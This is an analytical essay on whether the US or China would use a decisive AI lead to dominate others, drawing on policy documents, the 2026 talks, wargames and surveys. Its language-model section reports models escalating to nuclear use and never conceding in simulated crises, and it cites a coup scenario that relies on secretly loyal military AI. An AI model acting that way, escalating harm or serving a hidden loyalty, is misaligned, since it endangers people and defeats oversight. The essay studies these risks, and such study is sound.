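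Developers and investors continued to call for an American lead in AI. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei described a strategy, which he credited to a RAND draft, in which democracies would use a lead in AI to achieve military superiority. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the same year that "the free world's very survival" was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar investment in computing and energy. He then started an investment fund that would profit from such spending and that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the AI war. Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

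OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Action Plan and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. In California, opponents of a bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. The companies making these arguments would benefit from the policies they wanted whether or not China was racing them, so their warnings are weak evidence that it was. The warnings could still be true, and researchers such as Matheny had worried about advanced AI before there was much money in it.

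The Transformer article also argues for a position, and it draws on a paper its author co-wrote criticizing the AI race narrative. But it criticizes a network that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, helped fund, which makes its account somewhat more credible.

If the account is right, the American desire for a decisive lead was largely defensive power-seeking. It depended on a factual belief about China, so evidence that China was not trying to build AGI might weaken that desire.

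### China's goal for 2030

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The goals were for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan (about 150 billion dollars at the time). The plan also included using AI in military command and weapons, but most of it is about research and industry, as is most of the American plan published eight years later.

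Being the main center leaves more room for other countries than "unchallenged" dominance does. China's milder wording may reflect a milder aim, but it may also reflect a weaker position. A rising country that announced a wish to dominate would encourage others to unite against it. Deng Xiaoping, who led China in the 1980s, advised the country to hide its strength and bide its time.

Xi Jinping was more openly competitive in a 2018 speech to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. He called AI a strategic lever to "seize the initiative in global scientific and technological competition" (translated in Johnson 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*). Xi also wants China to control its own chips, software and data. In May 2024 the state set up a third national fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). China began this spending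 with the first fund in 2014, and American export controls later made it more urgent.

China also uses its position as a supplier against its rivals. In 2025 it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products require. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the controls cut supplies to the United States and other countries. Both governments have shown that they will withhold something their rival needs, but neither case shows that they would use such power to rule anyone.

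### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that AGI has moved from a distant research goal to the center of Chinese policy. The 2017 plan already listed research on general AI models. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the national government backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI". Inner Mongolia and Anhui held general-AI competitions that attracted more than 120 companies and 300 teams. In August 2025 the State Council issued its AI+ plan for spreading AI through the economy and government, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson thinks advanced research and wide use support each other, so evidence that China wants one is not evidence that it doesn't want the other.

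Others think China puts everyday uses of AI first. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story of a race to AGI misleading and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Brookings describes Chinese companies as competing to make models cheaper, attract users, and put the models into cars, phones and robots. Most leading Chinese models are free to download, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Brookings names two exceptions who talk about AGI, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba. Wu has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

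Part of this disagreement is about terminology. The Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could describe either a chatbot that handles many tasks or a machine that matches the best humans. A provincial competition for general-purpose AI may therefore have little to do with AGI as Americans understand it. Johnson reads the AI+ plan as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark, while Transformer points out that the plan never mentions AGI. They can both be right, since Johnson infers the aim from the plan's many references to large models and AI agents.

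Translation can also make an aim sound more aggressive. Johnson quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", but elsewhere he translates the same Chinese words as gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage. The original has no word for "decisive" and means something closer to getting in early. A reader looking for evidence of a bid for decisive advantage could easily attribute the word to Xi when the translator added it.

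China's actions are more informative than the terms it uses. Transformer finds no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. Brookings reports that after Washington allowed sales of the H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to help Chinese chipmakers. A government that thought a few months' lead would decide who rules the world would want every good chip it could get, but one that expected a long contest might refuse them to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

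Chinese companies also have much less to spend. Zhipu, one of the better-known developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think a general intelligence must learn by acting in the physical world.

But China's focus on efficiency and everyday uses may come from necessity. Brookings attributes it partly to American export controls, which make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match their rivals' computing power. Modest behavior is evidence of modest aims only if the country could have done something more ambitious, and the small American atomic arsenal of 1946 raises the same problem. We could learn more from China's behavior if it ever has as many good chips as the United States.

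Even if Johnson is right, wanting AGI is different from wanting domination. A planner who sees AGI as an economic technology, like the steam engine, might pursue it as hard to make an aging country richer as a conqueror would to dominate others. Johnson's evidence is about technological leadership, economic growth and independence from foreign suppliers. He adds that Beijing sees AGI as a source of international power, but his example is Alibaba's plan for a global computing network, which resembles the American plan to sell AI to friendly countries.

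### Would AGI bring dominance?

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that the truth is a mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and it may never do so. This fits the evidence better than either extreme, since there are both local AGI programs and limits on chip imports.

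CNAS also considers what would happen if one of the two countries succeeded. It describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power.

| Mechanism | How it could affect a bid for domination |
|---|---|
| Faster growth and production | Pays for power, but slowly, and rivals may copy the technology |
| Influence over the world's information | Could weaken foreign resistance without a war |
| New military capabilities | Could disarm or coerce a rival directly |
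| Misalignment or loss of control | Could ruin the leader along with everyone else |
| Later political effects | Could strengthen the leader's government or divide its society |

CNAS finds that building AGI would not automatically lead to dominance. The country would have to apply it to particular tasks, and AGI would have to do them better or more cheaply than the alternatives. That may sometimes be impossible. If CNAS is right, a government's motives would matter more, because a government that had to turn AGI into weapons step by step could decide at any point that wealth was enough, whereas one that gained a decisive advantage overnight would face a single choice.

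But the argument is weaker for superintelligence. CNAS is considering human-level AI, and a million tireless AI workers of ordinary human ability might well leave nuclear deterrence intact. Systems far more capable than people might find ways around deterrence that human analysts have not thought of.

CNAS divides the contest into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. These phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or in secret. Leaders might then fail to notice that their rival had pulled ahead, or might react to a breakthrough that never happened.

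Some advice to American policymakers is cooperative, such as creating diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. But CNAS also recommends that officials rehearse how they might keep China from building AGI, and that they prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China builds it first. These ideas are mainly defensive, and CNAS does not speak for the government. Still, a Chinese official who read them could reasonably conclude that influential Americans would not let China have AGI on any terms.

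### The talks of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and discussed AI with Xi. Shortly before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Afterward, he said that the two countries would hold talks on AI. According to Malay Mail (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the meeting lists purchases of aircraft, soybeans and poultry but does not mention AI.

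In June the Communist Party's newspaper called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). By September Chinese state media were claiming that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries in July. China's commerce ministry said the first discussion took place that month within the countries' trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

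Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the day after the visit, lists an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's statement also covers both. It calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that, by the White House's account, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

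The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. In it, Xi proposes that the two countries make sure AI always remains under human control, but he does not say that Trump agreed to this.

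| Commitment | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Start a government dialogue on AI (May) | Spoken, and missing from the fact sheet | Spoken by the foreign ministry |
| Hold the dialogue by or in November (September) | Written | Written |
| Set up a channel for AI incidents (September) | Written | Written |
| Use the term "super intelligence" (September) | Written | Missing from the written list |
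| Involve humans in military decisions that use AI (November) | Spoken by Bessent | Missing from the written account |

Only the dialogue and the incident channel therefore appear in writing on both sides, and neither limits what anyone may build. A channel could still prevent a war if, for example, an AI system attacked a foreign network by mistake and that country's government had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. Ambitious and restrained governments would both benefit from this, so agreeing to a channel is weak evidence of a government's motives.

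The agreement on military decisions would be more substantial, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets without reading it would still count as "involved". In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts.

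More importantly, a president or general secretary who wanted to dominate the world with AI would also insist on human control, as long as he was the one in control. The pledges address the danger that machines will act on their own, so even governments that distrust each other can agree to them.

The two leaders' attitudes to regulation are no better as evidence of their motives. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Limits on AI would set back the leading country most. Xi might therefore favor them out of concern for safety or to overtake the United States, and Trump might resist them because he wants to rule the world or only to protect American companies.

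The talks have not changed the main instruments of the rivalry. After the May meeting, CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* observed that the new trade board appeared to leave advanced chips, AI and export controls "outside the room".

### Why public documents are weak evidence of intent

Governments write public plans partly for voters, and promising to win a race is more popular than promising to come second. Leaders with no wish to rule other countries can therefore use such language, while a leader who did have that wish would have good reason not to state it.

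Plans are also a way to get money. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Chinese officials and companies have the same incentive to use the words in the central government's plans. Winners of the competition in Anhui could receive subsidies worth millions of dollars, so a company might call its product general AI to get funding, just as an American contractor might mention China.

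Rivals may take a country's AI plans more literally than intended. When the Action Plan came out, Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant told her that its opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The line can therefore make the race more dangerous even if it referred only to market share. Three days after the plan appeared, China's premier, Li Qiang, used the same conference to propose a world organization for cooperation on AI, which made China look generous by comparison, whatever its leaders intended.

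Secret documents would be better evidence. *NSC 68* gave the American government's reasons for rejecting preventive war, and the government kept it secret for 25 years. Any similar papers on AI are probably secret. Leaders also may not have decided yet what they would do with a decisive advantage, since few have had to consider the question.

Governments' aims also change. Between 2022 and 2026, American policy went from seeking the largest possible lead in chips, to selling China the H200, to reportedly tightening the restrictions again. By September 2026, an administration whose adviser had dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent was naming a dialogue after superintelligence. The Action Plan is evidence about only one president. If each new American president has a 20 percent chance of being willing to dominate the world, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the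 next three will be willing is 49 percent.

China's aims could change after Xi, who is 73, because nothing he has said about AI binds his successor. They may look steadier because he has led the country since 2012 and removed the presidential term limit in 2018.

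## Simulations, surveys and forecasts

Few leaders have had to consider what they would do with a decisive strategic advantage, but researchers can simulate that position and observe what people do. The existing games were designed for other purposes, mostly teaching people about AI risks or rehearsing a crisis, so they offer only indirect evidence about who would try to dominate.

### Games about an AI race

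*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total. In the game, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and which branches of AI research to fund, without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then works out the results, which can change a team's budget and its military, diplomatic or cyber power.

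Races between the teams tended to destabilize the imaginary world, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players repeatedly made agreements, but whether those agreements would hold was a recurring problem. Three senior facilitators described these patterns to an interviewer, based on the games they had run. People who have watched dozens of games can describe what usually happens, but they probably remember the dramatic ones best, so their memories are a poor basis for estimating how often a team with a large lead tried to rule the others.

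The rules also affect what players do. Intelligence Rising starts from conditions that resemble a race, so a team that races is partly following the game's design. The agreements are more informative because players reached them despite those conditions. But the game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and players who notice this may cooperate because they think it is the right answer.

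RAND runs shorter exercises called "Day After AGI". Girven, who works on them, reported in October 2025 that RAND had held 52 two-hour sessions with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, using nine crises. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now gives the number of simulations as in the hundreds.

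*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the crisis most relevant to a bid for dominance. In six sessions, players acted as senior officials advising the American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had already reached AGI and asked the government for support.

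Players' recommendations depended on their beliefs. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

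This fits the argument, which formal models also support, that fear can drive a race even if no one wants to rule. But the players' beliefs may not have caused their advice. Someone who already favors a hard line against China may find it easier to believe that the first country to build AGI will win everything.

The exercise could not show whether anyone would try to dominate the world. Every player was on the American side, imaginary staff supplied the options, and the session ended with advice to the president, so no player held a decisive advantage. Predd and colleagues summarize the players' reasoning but do not count their votes.

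A third group of games is linked to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which an American company builds superintelligence with a Chinese competitor close behind. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write it, but did not publish a tally of how often the players raced, cooperated or tried to take over. A full game can last six hours or more, and the person running it has to decide on the spot whether an unexpected move works. If that person thinks a small lead in AI is decisive, players with a small lead will tend to win.

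Kokotajlo had argued since 2019 that one project could get far enough ahead to take over, so he already had a view when he came to these games. The scenario is also faster than its authors expected. Their median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035 when it was published, and they described the scenario as closer to their single most likely outcome. A slower scenario would give rivals more time to catch up, so fewer players would get a chance to dominate.

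| Exercise | Roles | Games | What the set-up assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Two states and two companies | 43 | The teams are in something like a race |
| Two Moonshots | American officials only | 6 | China is racing, and AGI may already exist |
| *AI 2027* exercises | Governments, AI companies and AI systems | About 25 before publication | AI improves very quickly |

None of these exercises provides a dependable figure for how often people race, cooperate or try to dominate.

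### How players differ from leaders

Players in these games can't lose a city or go to prison. That should make them bolder, because fear of failure is one of the main things that holds a cautious actor back. But they also gain no real power by winning, so someone who would love to rule the world has less reason to try in a game. We can't tell which effect is larger. The experiments on power and selfishness did offer a real reward, because the students kept the money they took.

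The players are also unusual. People who choose to play a game about AI catastrophe probably worry about it more than most, and in Two Moonshots the players who worried most about safety were the most willing to compromise. Organizers sometimes select players for a particular purpose. For the *AGI × Animals Wargame*, adapted from the *AI 2027* exercise, they chose people for their potential influence on the animal movement and gave them roles that matched their expertise. That makes sense for planning a movement's strategy, but such a group isn't representative of a government cabinet.

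Some exercises do have the right players. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played cabinet members. But the crisis they faced was the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, which gave them no opportunity to seek dominance. The crisis in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) is about biological threats, so it doesn't test the wish for dominance either.

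A better game would start after one side had gained the advantage. The organizers would randomly assign half of the groups to play a government that wants only to be safe, and the other half to play one that wants national greatness. If both halves attacked equally often, motive would seem to matter little. Researchers could use the results to estimate how much difference a motive makes, but not how many real leaders have it, because the organizers would have assigned it.

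### Language models as national leaders

Language models can play many more games than officials can. Early experiments, such as one by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test at King's College London, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

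On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale where the first use of a nuclear weapon was 450 and all-out war was 1,000, but showed the models only verbal descriptions, not the scores. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

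In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the disputed area. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, which a random accident built into the simulation turned into all-out war. Eight of the 30 available actions involved some concession to the other side, and no model ever chose one.

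| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or began a strategic nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

(The wins leave out games that a model played against itself. The percentages include them.)

Payne argues that these results challenge the idea that material power decides outcomes. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear forces but lost every game against the other models, because its opponents came to expect that it would not use those forces. He concludes that capability brings no strategic benefit without the willingness to use it. If that were true of real states, a restrained country with a large lead in AI might gain little from that lead, and a reckless rival could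 coerce it.

But the rules largely guarantee this result. On each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gains enough territory wins, so the rules directly reward willingness to escalate. Threats to destroy cities also count in full only after somebody has used a nuclear weapon, which rewards using one. If the rules had awarded territory to the side with more warheads, capability would have looked decisive instead.

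The instructions pushed in the same direction. In one crisis, they said that whichever model struck first would "likely survive and dominate." In another, they said that backing down would make allies defect. Payne is puzzled that no model ever made a concession, and suggests that training or fear for their reputation might explain it. A simpler explanation is that the instructions for several crises described concession as a disaster.

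Comparisons between models are more informative, because all three played under the same rules. In the crisis about allies, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same crisis, with the same forces, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. This is close to the test for whether motive is a key factor, since capability stays fixed and the outcome changes with the player. But each result comes from a single game, so chance may explain part of the difference. An earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros gives some reason to think the differences between models are real. It covered nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and there too Google's models were ruthless and OpenAI's very cooperative.

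The same model could also escalate much further in some games than in others. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest-scoring action had a median score of 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward but not using them. In games with a deadline, the median was 900. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the accompanying stories. In two of the four stories with deadlines, the model's state or government also faced destruction. Either way, someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would not have seen how far it could escalate.

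### What would AI advisers recommend?

These experiments are most relevant to the advice an AI-enabled actor might receive. If models differ as much as Payne's did, two presidents with the same goals and weapons could get very different advice because they bought different models. The motive to seek dominance might then come partly from how a supplier trained its model.

How a leader asks an AI for advice may matter just as much. A government that is about to lose its lead in AI has the strongest reason to use that lead soon, and its officials would naturally tell their AI adviser that time is running out. Payne's results suggest that some models may become much more aggressive when told this, even if the officials don't want aggressive advice.

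A real adviser would also have less influence than Payne's models, which made the decisions themselves in a fictional game. It would answer to people who could ask for other options or say no. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The simulations are a poor guide to how human leaders would act. Payne notes that an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Models have no family or city to lose, and they have learned from a large Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Payne also suggests that people may have avoided nuclear war since 1945 partly by luck, but luck can't explain the gap between his games and the historical record. If real crises between nuclear powers carried the 95 percent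 risk of nuclear use seen in his games, the chance of getting through even two without it would be one in 400.

Officials may nevertheless start to use models to predict their rivals. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two U.S. House committees played Washington in a cyber crisis, and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent may imitate China's hackers well, but it has learned mostly from attacks, not from the occasions when Beijing decided against one. Legislators who practice against it could come to believe that China is more aggressive than it is, and the temptation to attack preventively depends partly on a rival's perceived intentions.

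### Surveys and forecasts

Numerical forecasts of a small group seizing power with AI seem to be scarce, and the closest surveys measure something else. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, about 73 percent said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. That answer combines how likely the scenario is with how bad it would be, and the scenario involves rulers who already have power rather than people who might seize it.

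Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 researchers in AI safety and governance for a 2021 report. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various causes were. One of the causes was intentional misuse, and the respondents disagreed widely. The answers don't measure how likely a seizure of power is, because misuse could include a terrorist with an engineered virus as well as a would-be dictator, and because respondents were assuming that a catastrophe had happened.

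The economist Bryan Caplan gave a more useful set of numbers in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), although he was not writing mainly about AI. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. His estimate was 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 percent if it fell to one. He therefore thought opportunity mattered a great deal, but that a single world government would probably avoid lasting tyranny. His figures don't show whether that is because its rulers would not want such power or because they would fail to keep it.

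Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, compared the main types of coup in a 2025 interview for the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He thinks AI makes it "a fair bit more plausible" that elected leaders will remove the limits on their own power. His reasons are the same as in the report and are about capability. He assumes that some leaders would want to seize power and does not estimate how many.

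He also told AXRP that a coup might succeed even if only 10 percent of a country's military AI were secretly loyal to its leader, as long as the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The risk therefore depends on how engineers program systems that mostly don't exist yet, so it is hard to forecast precisely.

People who study the danger also disagree about which outcomes to count. Some worry mainly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state. Some count only a deliberate seizure of power, while others include a slow drift in which a few people become so rich that governments serve them. Some would count rule by thousands of people as well as rule by one. Two forecasters could give very different estimates because they are forecasting different events.

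Two forecasters could also give the same probability of domination for different reasons. One might accept the earlier illustration, in which a 0.1 chance of an attempt leads to a 1 percent chance of domination. Another might also arrive at 1 percent by thinking that the option has only a 0.02 chance of existing, that anyone who had it would certainly use it, and that the attempt would succeed half the time. Only the first should put a lot of effort into choosing restrained leaders, because the second expects any leader with the option to use it.

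Forecasters could avoid this confusion by answering a separate question about motive, such as how likely the current American president or Chinese leader would be to use a decisive advantage within five years of gaining it. But nobody could check their answers unless one of those leaders gained the advantage. Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that events soon settle. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Lifland ranks first on the leaderboard of RAND's forecasting project. That is a good reason to take his forecasts of AI progress seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust anyone's estimate of what a leader would do with power that nobody has ever had.
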